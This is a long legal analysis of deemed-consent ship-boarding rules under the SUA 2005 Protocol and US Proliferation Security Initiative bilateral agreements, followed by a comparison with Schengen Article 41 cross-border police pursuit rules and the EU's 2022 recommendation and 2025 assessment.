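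Detention requires a separate decision by the flag state. If officers find evidence of an offence, the flag state "may authorize" them to hold the ship, its cargo and the people on board while it decides what happens to those held. The US State Department's legal analysis, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols of 2005 to the Convention Concerning Safety of Maritime Navigation* (2007), states that advance consent under 5(d) or 5(e) does not authorize detention or any other enforcement action. Without express authorization, officers may take further measures only to relieve imminent danger to people's lives, or where another agreement between the states allows it.

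### When the four hours begin

The four hours start when the flag state acknowledges receiving a request to confirm nationality, not when the requesting state sends it. This starting point leaves two large gaps.

If the flag state never acknowledges the request, the four hours never begin. The flag state has then broken its duty to acknowledge requests immediately, but Article 8bis attaches no consequence to the breach. The requesting state could argue that a government shouldn't benefit from its own failure to respond, but a legal adviser would be rash to approve a boarding on that argument, because the same article forbids boarding without express authorization.

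Suppose the flag state confirms after twenty minutes that the ship is on its registry. The officers then ask for permission to board and get no reply. On the plain wording of 5(d), the flag state has responded in time, because the four-hour deadline applies to the request to confirm nationality, and no new deadline starts for the request to board. The wording gives little support for reading "no response" more broadly, as no answer to the whole inquiry, although it makes little sense to let a flag state avoid the rule by answering only half.

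Sending both requests in one message saves time but doesn't clearly close this gap, because a reply about nationality alone is still a response. Even a message that the registry is looking into the matter might count as one, since Article 8bis doesn't define "response". A drafter who wants silence to count as consent should start the clock when the request reaches the named contact point and stop it only for a decision on boarding.

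### A request on a Friday night

In a hypothetical case, a foreign coast guard cutter is alongside a freighter that officers suspect of carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. The freighter is traveling at 15 knots and is 90 nautical miles from a third country's territorial sea, so it will get there in six hours. The flag state has filed a 5(d) notification. All times are local to the flag state's capital.

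- **Friday, 22:00.** The cutter's headquarters telephones the flag state's contact point, asks it to confirm the ship's nationality, and follows up by email.
- **22:30.** A night clerk acknowledges the request. The four hours begin.
- **Saturday, 02:30.** Nobody has responded. The freighter has covered 67.5 miles and has 22.5 left. The cutter may now board.
- **03:00.** The boarding team has told the master that it is coming, and he has a chance to call the owner and the flag state. The flag state's office doesn't answer him either.
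- **05:00.** The team finds crates that match its information. Headquarters asks the flag state for permission to detain the ship.
- **07:00.** The search is over and no reply has come. Unless lives are in imminent danger or another agreement applies, the team has no authority to hold the ship.
- **08:30.** The freighter enters the third country's territorial sea, where Article 8bis no longer applies.

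The only useful thing the cutter's government can still do is warn the third country, whose own officers can search the ship in port. It should have started doing so during the night.

If the clerk had been away from his desk until Monday, the four hours would not have started, and the freighter would have crossed the line unsearched at 04:00 on Saturday. The same would have happened if the registry had confirmed the nationality at 22:50 while the official with the power to permit a boarding was asleep. So a flag state with an efficient registry and a slow ministry can be harder to deal with than one that acknowledges the call and then does nothing. With a 5(e) notification, the team could have boarded soon after 22:00 and had the whole night to search, but it would still have needed an answer before detaining anyone.

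### Why the rule became optional

The first proposals for revising the convention dealt with new offences. Klein traces the boarding rules to August 2002, when the United States suggested borrowing from the 1988 UN drug convention, the UN protocol on migrant smuggling and the cooperation agreements on drug trafficking in the Caribbean. According to Beckman, people had speculated in 2001 that the United States wanted a right to board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction without asking the flag state.

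Two shipowners' federations and an international trade union confederation opposed anything of that kind. In *Comments on draft article 8bis* (ICS, ISF and ICFTU, 2004), they insisted on the flag state's express authorization, given either ship by ship or through a bilateral agreement. So they could accept advance permission if two governments had negotiated it.

The three organizations worried most about the ship's master. Armed people who approach his ship and say they are officers may be pirates, and a master who thinks so may try to evade a lawful boarding party. The organizations therefore wanted a guarantee that he would have "sufficient time to verify" the authorization with the flag state before anyone boarded.

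They got part of this. The final text requires the boarding state to tell the master that it intends to board and to give him the opportunity to contact the owner and the flag state as early as possible, but the officers don't have to wait until he has an answer. Deemed authorization also makes it harder for him to check, because he would be calling the same government that has just failed to answer the requesting state. He could verify at most that his flag state had filed a notification.

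Governments objected to the deadline itself. Hamid and Win, who are more useful on the negotiations than on the final text, cite a May 2004 IMO committee report for China's view that a duty to respond as quickly as possible was enough. China pointed out that states have different time zones and public holidays. For example, noon on a winter Friday in Washington is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Palau, a party to the Protocol. Hamid and Win say that by May 2005 most delegates considered a time limit unnecessary, or too constraining and unworkable.

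The protocol's text suggests that the drafters considered these objections, although Hamid and Win write that they overlooked them. A state that dislikes the deadline need not accept it. For a state that does, the four hours start only when it acknowledges the request, so they can't run out while its office is empty. This also makes the rule easy to frustrate, because a state can delay its acknowledgement. The Chinese objection still has some force even for a state that opts in, since the night clerk who acknowledges a request may have no power to decide on it.

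In its analysis, the State Department argued for the regime mainly on the grounds that agreed procedures save time, because states don't have to negotiate "time-consuming ad hoc boarding arrangements" while a crime is under way. It also stressed that the procedures do not change existing maritime law or freedom of navigation. The United States planned to handle requests through a national command center, probably under the head of the Coast Guard, with immediate access to the US ship registry.

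A government with an office like that should have little trouble meeting a four-hour deadline. Yet the same analysis states, without giving a reason, that the United States will file neither notification. The refusal weakened whatever chance the options had of being adopted, since a small flag state could fairly ask why it should let the US Navy board its ships on terms the United States would not accept from anyone.

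### Who has joined, and who has opted in

The IMO's status document of 14 January 2025 lists 53 parties to the Protocol. It records no notifications under 5(d) or 5(e), so the four-hour rule apparently applied to no ships nineteen years after states adopted it.

The Dutch Treaty Database has a later list that adds Cyprus, which acceded on 28 April 2025. The Protocol took effect for Cyprus on 27 July. This brings the count to 54 parties, while Beckman gives 55 as of the same month; neither source explains the difference. The Dutch page prints declarations from nine states, and none opts in to either rule. The database may not include every notice sent to the IMO, so it is weaker evidence than the IMO's own document, but there is no sign of a change.

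The parties include Panama, the Marshall Islands and Greece, which have some of the largest ship registers. Liberia, which also has one of the largest, is not on the list, and neither are China and Japan. Beckman criticizes the states of South, Southeast and East Asia for not joining. Australia, Italy and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified.

Every party must name an office to receive and answer boarding requests, and must send its details to the Secretary-General within a month of joining. But the January 2025 document lists contact points for only France, Latvia, San Marino, Sweden and the United States. Some of the other 48 parties may have sent their details by another route. If Panama has not, for example, an officer who wants to board a suspect Panamanian ship would first have to work out whom to call, and the procedure was meant to remove that delay.

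Hamid and Win blamed the four-hour rule for the low membership, which stood at 22 when they wrote. Because the rule is optional, it isn't a sound legal reason for staying out, though a widespread misreading of it may have deterred some governments. Beckman's explanation is broader. Transport ministries usually lead on IMO treaties, and their delegates are seldom security experts. Many governments also feared that the Protocol would let powerful states such as the United States interfere with commercial shipping, and the threat of terrorism at sea seemed to have faded by the time of the debate.

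One likely reason the 50-odd states that did join chose neither option is that opting in brings a flag state little. A state that opts in gives every other party easier access to its ships and gets no matching access in return, because the others need not opt in. Its shipowners may object, and some could move their ships to another register. In a bilateral treaty, a government can bargain for something in exchange, and several flag states have agreed to such treaties that count silence as consent, some of which do so after only two hours.

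Beckman still thinks the boarding rules are a good model for regional agreements, mainly because their safeguards go much further than those in the drug treaties and US bilateral agreements they drew on. He doesn't expect many more governments to join soon. Interest did not grow even after Houthi forces attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea, and he thinks it would probably grow only if a major terrorist incident closed a passage such as the Strait of Malacca or the Suez Canal.

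## Boarding agreements in which a flag state's silence counts as consent

The United States secured a two-hour rule from individual flag states while governments at the IMO were still arguing over a four-hour one. On 11 February 2004 Liberia agreed that if it left an American boarding request unanswered for two hours, the United States could treat its silence as consent. Panama accepted the same rule on 12 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Panama Agree on Boarding Rules for Ships Suspected of Carrying WMD* (2004). At the time more ships flew Panama's flag than any other, and Liberia's came second.

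Both agreements belong to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a cooperation among states to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. President George W. Bush launched it in May 2003, a few months after the Spanish frigate *Navarra* stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea on 9 December 2002 (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. The Spanish handed the ship to the Americans, who let the missiles go on to Yemen, the buyer, because they had no legal ground to keep them.

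Joining the PSI does not give a state the right to board another state's ships. Under its statement of principles (published by the French Foreign Ministry), states need only "seriously consider" letting others board their ships. A navy without a treaty had to ask permission through diplomatic channels, which the Taipei Times (2004) called unwieldy and time-consuming. The US government therefore negotiated bilateral treaties modeled on its counterdrug agreements (U.S. Department of State, *Ship Boarding Agreements*).

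The department's *Treaties and Agreements* page lists nine partners: the Bahamas, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia and Panama. Antigua and Barbuda signed on 26 April 2010, according to the Turkish research center EDAM, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines signed the same year, bringing the total to eleven.

### What each treaty makes of silence

The later treaties differ from the Liberian rule in ways that affect boarding teams. The State Department published those with the Marshall Islands, Belize, Croatia, Mongolia and the Bahamas under matching titles, such as *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands*.

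| Flag state (year signed) | Time to answer | Clock starts at | What silence permits | Notice to end the treaty | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands (2004) | 4 hours | Acknowledgment of the request | Boarding, questioning and search | 1 year | Commissioner of maritime affairs |
| Croatia (2005) | 4 hours | Receipt of a written request | Nothing | 6 months | Commandant of the navy |
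| Belize (2005) | 2 hours | Acknowledgment, itself due within 2 hours | A check of the ship's papers if a further call also fails, then questioning and search if the ship proves to be Belizean | 1 year | Commandant of the coast guard |
| Mongolia (2007) | 2 hours | Receipt of the request | Boarding, questioning and search | 6 months | Head of the intelligence agency |
| Bahamas (2008) | 2 hours, for nationality only | First request | Nothing | 6 months | Senior civil servant at the national security ministry |

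The agreements with Croatia and the Bahamas set deadlines for a reply but don't treat silence as consent. The Croatian agreement rules that out by requiring Croatia's "express written authorization" for any boarding that international law doesn't allow on other grounds. The Bahamian agreement requires a quick answer on nationality and "best efforts" on everything else, but has no clause on what happens if no answer comes. A State Department copy printed in 2011 marks the Bahamian agreement as not yet in force.

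An officer who meets a Cypriot, Maltese, Antiguan or Vincentian ship should therefore check that country's own clause on silence rather than rely on newspaper summaries. For example, Vella (2007), in *War on terror spreads to Malta’s global shipping fleet*, writes that American boardings would always depend on the Maltese government's consent. That would be true whether Malta had to consent expressly or could consent by saying nothing.

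The notice periods limit how quickly a government can withdraw from these agreements. The Marshall Islands could not cancel its treaty during an incident to protect a particular ship, because the treaty would bind it for another year. Cyprus's agreement has a shorter notice period of 90 days. Both agreements bind a state more firmly than an opt-in notification under the SUA Protocol, which a state may withdraw at any time.

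### Which gaps the bilateral texts close

The Marshall Islands agreement uses almost the same wording as the SUA rule and has the same two gaps. The time limit for a response doesn't start until the flag state acknowledges the request, and a reply that addresses only nationality may count as a response.

Mongolia's agreement avoids the problem of a missing acknowledgment because its two-hour period starts when the request is received. In the Friday-night case described earlier, the cutter had to wait until 02:30. If the freighter had been Mongolian, the team could have boarded at midnight, when the ship was still 60 miles from the third country's waters. If the search had then taken as long as it did in that case, the team would have found the crates at 02:30.

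The parties could still disagree about whether a request has been "received" if no one is on duty to take it. The treaty obliges each side to keep contact points that can receive and answer requests at any time, so the United States could reasonably argue that an email delivered to the right address had been received. A drafter could avoid the dispute by defining receipt as delivery to a named address or number.

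Mongolia's deadline, however, applies only to the question of nationality. Belize's covers both nationality and permission to board, so confirming the registration is not a full answer. Croatia's agreement combines the two improvements, with a deadline that runs from receipt and covers both questions, but it does not treat silence as consent when the deadline passes.

Belize may also ask for more information or more time. If it misses the deadline, the United States must call again to find out why, and may go ahead only if it cannot reach the Belizean authority at all. An official can therefore apparently prevent a boarding by answering the call and saying that the government is still deciding, so the clause helps when the office is unstaffed but is little use against a government that is stalling.

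The agreements also differ on what the team may do once it finds something. Under the Marshall Islands text, deemed authorization allows the team to check the ship's papers, ask questions and search the ship, but not to detain it, so the team would again need an answer before the freighter got away. Under Mongolia's text, officers who find evidence may also detain the ship, its cargo and the people on board while they wait for instructions.

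That paragraph has a drafting flaw. It gives the detention power to officers of "the first Party", a phrase the treaty defines only in the preceding rule, on ships that show no flag and claim to have no papers. A defense lawyer could argue that the power is limited to those ships. The natural reading covers other ships too, since the paragraph has its own heading, but anyone copying the clause should write "the requesting Party" instead.

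### Why large registers accepted the rule

Liberia and Panama run open registers, which accept ships whose owners live elsewhere. Owners choose such flags for lower fees and lighter rules, and can switch to another if it suits them better. A register that let a foreign navy search its ships might have expected to lose some customers.

But the concession was narrow. The treaties apply only to ships that officers reasonably suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or related materials, and few owners want to carry such cargo. A flag state that answers in time can still refuse. According to the Taipei Times, the Liberian registry pointed out that US authorities would still have to contact it before boarding any vessel.

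Shipping analysts quoted in the same report thought the US was already stopping ships on the high seas at will, and that the pact mainly made the practice legal. An Associated Press report by Harris (2004), *Agreement gives U.S. Navy search rights over thousands of ships*, also describes the pact this way. If the analysts were right, Liberia gained a procedure and a telephone call in exchange for giving up little that it could have defended in practice.

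The registry presented the agreement as good for business. Yoram Cohen, head of the company that manages the registry, told the trade site MarineLink that its ships could "feel more secure under the US security umbrella". Cohen had an obvious interest in reassuring his customers, but ships under a flag with a reputation for clean cargo may also have less trouble in port.

Each new signature made it harder for shipowners to avoid the two-hour rule by changing flags. After Panama signed, Liberia, Panama and the members of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) together accounted for almost half of the world's commercial tonnage. The Marshall Islands' signature raised the share above 50 percent, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004). That figure overstates how much shipping the silence clauses covered, because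 it includes the ships of PSI members, such as Britain and Japan, that had not agreed to any two-hour rule.

The same aim of leaving no refuge explains why the United States signed a treaty with Mongolia, which has no coast. At the signing in 2007, the U.S. Department of State described the treaty as a response to Mongolia's growing open ship registry.

Bargaining power probably mattered too. In February 2004 Liberia had an interim government, its civil war had ended only months earlier, and it was too weak to risk antagonizing the United States over a clause about nuclear cargo. The treaties are formally reciprocal, so the Marshall Islands police may ask to search American merchant ships, but as with the Caribbean agreements, this right is of little use to a country with one patrol boat.

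### A company that answers for a state

A flag state needs someone available at all hours to answer boarding requests within two hours. Liberia gave this job to the Liberian International Ship & Corporate Registry (LISCR), a private company with headquarters in the United States. MarineLink reports that LISCR representatives worked with US officials on the draft agreement, and that the company gives or refuses consent to a boarding as Liberia's agent.

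A parallel drug agreement provides for this without naming a company. The text on the website of Liberia's foreign ministry, *Cooperation to Suppress Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*, is an unsigned copy from 2004. It names "the Agent of the Commissioner of Maritime Affairs", a role provided for in Liberian maritime law, as the authority that answers requests. It also has the two-hour silence clause, with the two hours starting when the request is acknowledged, so the US was offering the same mechanism for drugs as for weapons.

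Because the company both keeps the register and decides on boarding, it can confirm a ship's registration and answer the boarding request in one call, without waiting for a ministry. In Mongolia, by contrast, the head of the intelligence agency answers requests, and he presumably has to get the registration details from someone else first.

Delegation can also create conflicts of interest. LISCR's income comes from shipowners, which might make it reluctant to approve a search that delays a good customer. It is also based in the country most likely to request a search, which might make it reluctant to refuse. These conflicts don't prove that the company has decided a case badly, but they are a reason for a government handing over this power to write down when the agent may consent alone, when it must call a minister, and who reviews the decision afterwards.

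The two-hour rule has not visibly driven shipowners away from Liberia's register. The register had just over 2,000 ships in 2004. When Liberia signed a shiprider agreement with the United States in May 2026, its foreign minister described the register as the world's largest by tonnage, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*. Many other things affect an owner's choice of flag, so the rule may still have deterred some owners.

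### Two drug treaties with opposite defaults

Treaties among many states have to define what a flag state's silence means for governments that never bargained with each other directly. Two agreements on drug smuggling at sea define it differently.

Under the Council of Europe's 1995 agreement, reprinted in the Irish Treaty Series (2007), the "intervening State" asks the flag state for authorization to stop and board. Article 6 forbids any action under the agreement without that authorization. Under Article 7, the flag state should decide within four hours of receiving the request "wherever practicable". If it does not answer, the intervening State may not board, even after the four hours have passed. This rule applies to every party, and the agreement has no option for a state to let its silence count as consent.

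A state that joins the 2003 Caribbean agreement gives the other parties standing permission to board its vessels, unless it chooses one of two alternatives under Article 16 when it joins. It can require its express consent for every boarding, so that silence counts as refusal. Or it can choose a four-hour rule, under which it is taken to have consented if it does not reply within four hours.

Belize requires express written consent for drug boardings under the Caribbean treaty, but for weapons shipments it agreed with the United States that silence can eventually permit a search. The difference may exist because drug boardings are routine in the Caribbean, while ships with nuclear cargo are rare and no government wants to be seen protecting one.

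### What is known about their use

The governments concerned would have to supply the number of requests, the share that flag states answered in time and the share in which silence counted as consent, but the treaties don't oblige them to publish anything. Under the Marshall Islands agreement, for example, the boarding state reports the results of each search to the other government, and the two review the agreement at least once a year.

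The early public record of the PSI is thin. By May 2004, its members had acknowledged only one interception, of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003, before any of these agreements existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) mentions early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure. None of these accounts describes a boarding that went ahead because a flag state failed to answer.

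The clause may still be useful if it is rarely invoked, because a registry that knows its silence will count as consent has a reason to keep staff available to answer boarding requests. But the clause would also be rarely invoked if registries would have answered in time anyway. Response times from before and after the treaties would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

Recent boardings of oil tankers show more clearly how permission works in practice, although they concern sanctions rather than weapons. On 20 December 2025, US forces boarded the *Centuries*, a tanker linked to Venezuela, with the authorization of Panama, its flag state. Jennifer Parker, a former Australian naval officer, discusses the case in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Tanker Boardings Appear Consistent With International Law* (2026) and writes that, in her experience, states with open registers commonly agree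 to such boardings because they have no real connection with the ship.

Panama expressly consented to the boarding of the *Centuries*, so the case does not test the silence rule. Crude oil also falls outside the PSI agreement. But Panama's 2004 text amends a broader 2002 arrangement that covers drugs, illegal fishing and contraband, and Parker does not specify whether Panama acted under that arrangement or simply agreed when asked.

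The *Marinera* case shows that a ship can flee and claim a new flag while officials are still working out which state to ask for permission to board. The tanker, then named *Bella 1*, refused a boarding by US forces, who were treating it as stateless, and set off across the Atlantic. On the way, its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and claimed Russian registration. US forces boarded it near Iceland on 7 January 2026.

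Parker considers the boarding probably lawful because a ship may not change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registration really changes, and paint alone is not enough. But she notes that owners can now register a ship online while it is at sea, and that it was unclear whether Russia had formally registered this one. Her conclusion depends on the answer, because if the registration was genuine, the United States needed Russia's consent or some other legal ground to board.

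An agreement with one flag state doesn't help once the ship has validly moved to another. Even two hours may be long enough to apply online for a new flag. Several PSI agreements leave a related gap because they exclude ships on bareboat charter in a country outside the agreement. A bareboat charterer hires a ship without a crew and runs it as his own, and some countries let him put it under their flag during the charter. To stop ships from escaping by changing flags, an agreement could provide that the ship's flag at the time of the request is the one that counts. That would bind the old flag state, but a new flag state that had not signed the agreement could still object.

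### Could Europe borrow these agreements?

The EU's idea of pre-authorized boardings for shadow-fleet tankers resembles the PSI treaties, some of which European states could in principle use already. Under their treaties, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia and Panama may each extend the same boarding rights to other countries that accept the same conditions. Spain, for example, could ask Panama for these rights without negotiating a treaty from scratch.

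Those rights would be less secure than the American ones. Panama could revoke them immediately by written notice, while the Marshall Islands has to give the United States a year's warning. They also wouldn't apply to oil, since they cover only weapons of mass destruction and related cargo. To cover oil, the EU would need the flag state to agree to a new definition of a suspect ship. That is harder to negotiate than a clause on nuclear weapons, because evading European sanctions may not be illegal in Panama or Liberia.

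By late 2026 European governments were boarding tankers on other grounds, such as the doubtful or false flags of the *Soufia 1* and *Midag*. Kallas's "pre-boarding agreements" would matter most for tankers with a genuine flag, because a boarding team would have no reason to challenge their papers.

The National Academies caution that American-style bilateral agreements may not be easy for others to copy. The United States made a narrow request to Liberia and Panama about a cargo nobody would defend. The EU would be asking registers to help enforce sanctions against a trade that pays them fees, and tanker owners would have a reason to leave any register that agreed for one that hadn't.

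## Police pursuit across Schengen land borders

In much of Europe, a treaty rule on cross-border pursuit lets police continue chasing a suspect over a land border without prior permission for that chase. Police chasing a car toward a border a minute away can't wait two hours for permission.

The Schengen area is named after the village in Luxembourg where Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed on 14 June 1985 to phase out checks at their common borders. The area now covers most of the European Union, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The five founders set out the detailed rules in the *Convention implementing the Schengen Agreement* (published in the Official Journal in 2000), which they signed on 19 June 1990 and which took effect on 1 September 1993. Article 2 lets people cross an internal border at any point without a check.

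A robber could now drive into the next country without slowing down, but the police chasing him would still have had to stop at the border. The governments therefore added "compensatory measures". The Council of the European Union's *Manual on cross-border operations* (2020), a guide for police forces, describes closer police cooperation as one of the most important. This cooperation includes a joint information system, cross-border surveillance and the right of pursuit in Article 41.

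### How a pursuit under Article 41 proceeds

Article 41 applies only to a chase already under way in the officers' own country. The person they are chasing must have been caught committing, or taking part in, an offence that the host state accepts for this purpose, or must have escaped from custody or prison. A detective who spots a man wanted for last year's burglary can't use Article 41 to follow him over the border.

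National law determines how recent the offence must be. In France, "in the act" also covers an offence someone has just committed, and a suspect found near the scene with incriminating objects, according to a country sheet from the European Judicial Network, which helps prosecutors with cross-border cases.

The chase must also be urgent, meaning that either the officers have no time to notify the neighboring state before they cross, or its police can't reach the scene in time to take over. Officers who give early warning therefore still have the right to cross if the neighboring state's police can't get there in time.

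Police do not need to cross the border if officers on the other side can intercept the suspect. *Přes hranice za spravedlností* (Hynková 2026) describes one such case. In the early hours of 23 June 2026, a thief stole a Renault van in the Czech town of Nové Město nad Metují. Czech police learned that it was heading for Poland and alerted Polish police through a joint Czech-Polish office. Polish officers found the van near Lewin Kłodzki with a Volkswagen escorting it, blocked both vehicles after a short chase and detained two men.

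Officers must contact the host state's authorities no later than the moment they cross the border. The Council's manual recommends that they alert their own central office as soon as a crossing looks possible, so that it can call its counterpart. Whom to call depends on the country. According to the European Judicial Network, officers entering Spain contact the nearest police and customs cooperation center, a joint office near the border, and may do so in English, French or Spanish. In Belgium, the local public prosecutor must also be told, or the federal prosecutor if nobody knows yet where the chase is going, according to the network's Belgian sheet.

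The host state can end the pursuit at any time. In France, the local prosecutor makes this decision. If the pursuing officers ask, the local police must stop the suspect to identify or arrest him.

Officers may continue the pursuit until someone in the host state objects, without the wait that a boarding team faces under the SUA Protocol. However, Article 41 requires them to contact the host state, with no exception for a broken radio or an unanswered call. Officers who cross without reaching anyone would be on weak legal ground, even if they had tried to make contact.

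### What each state decides for itself

The convention leaves three choices to the host state, which makes them in a declaration and may choose differently for each neighbor.

- **Offences.** It can accept a fixed list of 14 kinds of offence, from murder and arson to leaving the scene of an accident that killed or seriously injured someone. Or it can accept all extraditable offences, which the manual explains as those with a maximum sentence of at least a year in both countries.
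- **Power to apprehend.** It can let foreign officers only follow the suspect. Or it can let them detain him until local police arrive, if local police can't intervene quickly enough and nobody has called off the pursuit.
- **Distance and time.** It can limit either, or neither.

The original declarations, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement between the Governments of the States of the Benelux Economic Union*, show how widely the founding states differed on pursuit. The table compares them with the current rule for Portuguese officers in Spain.

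| Pursuit from and into | Offences | May the officers apprehend? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg into Germany | All extraditable | Yes | None |
| Germany into Luxembourg | The list | Yes | 10 km |
| Germany into Belgium | All extraditable | Only in the first 30 minutes after crossing | None |
| Germany into France | The list | No | None |
| Germany into the Netherlands | All extraditable | Yes, on public roads and in places open to the public | A zone 10 km wide along the border |
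| Portugal into Spain | A list | No | 50 km or 2 hours |

Under Article 41, neighboring countries should aim for equivalent arrangements on both sides of their border. Germany gave officers from four neighbors everything the article allows, and none of the four gave German officers as much in return.

Even the two 10 km limits are measured differently. The Dutch declaration describes a strip along the border, so a car that turns and drives parallel to the border could stay inside the strip for an hour. Luxembourg's declaration sets the limit from "the crossing of the border", so a German patrol there might have to give up 10 km from where it crossed, even if Germany is only 2 km away. Anyone drafting a distance limit should specify where to measure from, and whether to measure by road or in a straight line.

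The Iberian limit has a similar problem. The European Judicial Network's Portuguese sheet quotes the 1998 agreement as allowing pursuit up to 50 km from the border "or" for no more than two hours. Under that wording, it is arguable whether police who are 60 km inside Spain after forty minutes may continue. The newsletter FECL (1993) described an earlier draft with the same figures as allowing up to 50 km *and* two hours at most, which suggests that both limits apply, but the phrase "whichever comes first" would have made this clear.

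That earlier draft also shows how reluctant governments could be. Spain and Portugal agreed on it in 1992 and meant it to take effect on 1 January 1993, but Portugal decided at the last minute not to sign. The two countries signed an agreement with the same figures nearly six years later.

One way states can widen these rights is by making a new declaration, which Article 41 permits only if it doesn't narrow the previous one. A government that lifts its distance limit by declaration therefore cannot restore it by a later declaration.

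The other way is a bilateral or regional treaty. Belgium now also relies on a police treaty with the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the European Judicial Network lists Polish agreements with Germany, Lithuania and Slovakia. An officer therefore has to check the current treaty for the border in question as well as the declaration. Some of the old limits have lasted. The network's French sheet, reviewed in April 2022, still listed the 10 km limit at the border with Luxembourg.

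### Rules for officers on foreign soil

Once across the border, the officers must obey the host state's law and the instructions of its local authorities. They must be easy to recognize by their uniforms, armbands or markings on their car. A plainclothes team in an unmarked car may not continue the chase without adding one of these. Every officer must also be able to prove their official status.

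Pursuing officers may bring their service weapons but may use them only in legitimate self-defence. What counts as a service weapon depends on the host state. The Belgian fact sheet in the Council of the European Union's *Manual on cross-border operations* (2014) excludes firearms above 9 mm, fully automatic fire and Tasers. A team that could not foresee crossing the border may have a submachine gun in the car, but nobody may carry or use it. Under the same fact sheet, officers must use their blue lights and siren in an emergency, and may go through a red light only after stopping.

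Officers may not enter private homes or any place that isn't accessible to the public. If the suspect drives into a locked warehouse, they have to wait outside for the local police. Article 41 covers only land borders, so it doesn't allow German police to follow a motorboat across Lake Constance into Swiss waters. However, a separate 1997 customs convention allows EU customs officers to pursue smugglers across sea borders as well.

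If the host state lets pursuing officers apprehend the suspect, they may search him for weapons and other dangerous objects, handcuff him while they take him to the local authorities, and seize what he is carrying. They can't question him at length or take him back across the border with them, and the arrest itself must be made by the local police.

A declaration that withholds the power to apprehend may restrict officers less than it appears to because, according to the Council's manual, it doesn't affect any right of citizen's arrest under national law. Article 73 of the French code of criminal procedure allows foreign officers to apprehend someone caught in the act in order to hand him to the French authorities. So German officers who may "only follow" a robber into France can in practice hold him. Spain's sheet rules out any arrest by the visiting officers and mentions no such exception.

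After every pursuit, even a failed one, the officers must report in person to the local authorities and stay available until the facts are reasonably clear. Their own force must help with any later inquiry or court case. Separate rules cover the officers' liability for damage and their legal status abroad.

The officers' home state also has little time to ask that the suspect be held for extradition. If he isn't a national of the host state, its police must release him within six hours of the arrest, not counting the hours between midnight and 9 a.m., unless they have received such a request.

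### The same chase over two borders

Suppose officers see an armed man rob a jeweler's shop near the border between Luxembourg and Germany, and follow his car at 120 km/h. Robbery is on the list, so both countries accept it as a ground for pursuit. In the first version, the robber flees from Luxembourg into Germany, and in the second, he flees from Germany into Luxembourg. Both versions use the rules in the 1990 declarations.

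| Time | Luxembourg officers, into Germany | German officers, into Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| 21:58 | Their control room calls the German police, who need 14 minutes to get a car there. | Their control room calls the Luxembourg police, who also need 14 minutes. |
| 22:00 | They cross the border behind the robber. | They cross the border behind the robber. |
| 22:05 | They are 10 km into Germany and continue. | They are 10 km into Luxembourg and must give up. |
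| 22:08 | A tire bursts and the robber's car stops 16 km from the border. They detain him. | The robber's car stops 6 km beyond the point where they gave up. He walks away. |
| 22:12 | German police arrive and arrest him. | Luxembourg police arrive and start looking for him. |

Under Germany's rules, the robber is in custody four minutes after his car breaks down. If he is French, for example, Luxembourg has until 13:12 the next day to send its request, because only an hour and 48 minutes of the six hours have passed by midnight and the count doesn't resume until 9 a.m. Under Luxembourg's rules, the German officers have the power to detain him but reach the limit on how far they may pursue him before they can use it.

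If the chase had gone into Belgium, the German officers could also have detained him at 22:08, because he would have crossed the border only eight minutes earlier. If the tire had burst at 22:35, they could only have kept him in sight until the Belgian police came.

The kind of offence can end a chase even sooner. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Police Pursue Vehicle Which Fled After Ramming Patrol Car* (2026) reports that a driver rammed a Luxembourg patrol car in September 2026 and fled, and that the pursuit ended in Trier, Germany. Germany lets foreign police continue a chase onto its territory for any extraditable offence, and a violent attack on police would normally qualify. Luxembourg allows this only for offences on a list, which doesn't mention such attacks. Unless the ramming amounted to a listed offence, such as attempted murder, German police chasing the same driver toward Luxembourg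 would have had to stop at the border.

### What EU governments recommended in 2022

EU governments tried to even out these differences in *Council Recommendation (EU) 2022/915*. It recommends that states accept pursuit for all extraditable offences and for other offences listed in its annex. It also recommends that, where national law permits, they accept pursuit of people who evade a police check, which would cover many drivers who refuse to stop.

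The Recommendation also calls for pursuit across river, lake and air borders, and for an end to limits on distance and time, so that a chase could continue until the host state's officers arrive. Visiting officers should be able to carry their weapons, use them to defend themselves and others, and use the same traffic privileges as local police. Their own force should be able to track their cars by GPS where the host state's law allows it.

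The governments were more cautious about the power to apprehend, recommending only that states "consider allowing" visiting officers to stop and provisionally detain a suspect. None of the text is binding. Denmark did not take part in adopting it, and Ireland did not take part in the section on pursuit.

### What the Commission found in 2025

The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the results in its *Assessment of the effect given by the Member States to Council Recommendation*, dated 31 January 2025. The assessment relied on a series of expert workshops and two sets of written answers that differ greatly in quality.

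One was a questionnaire the Commission sent out in November 2023. All 27 EU members and the four associated countries returned it, and the members answered 96.4 percent of the questions on average. They most often skipped the questions on pursuit and surveillance. The other was a "roadmap" compiled by successive Council presidencies. Only 13 members and Europol, the EU's police agency, contributed, and only eight members answered more than half of its questions.

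In the questionnaire, twelve members confirmed that they had acted on the pursuit recommendations after June 2022. Others said they had changed nothing because their bilateral agreements already covered most of the points. The number of members that allow generous pursuit rights may be higher or lower than twelve.

According to the roadmap, eight members reported that they had lifted all limits on distance and time, so visiting officers can continue a pursuit until local officers arrive. Two more were negotiating with neighbors to lift limits on distance, and one still applied a 25 km limit to a neighbor. Four accepted pursuit for every offence in the annex. Eight let visiting officers carry and use their service weapons and equipment, while one required case-by-case approval for weapons.

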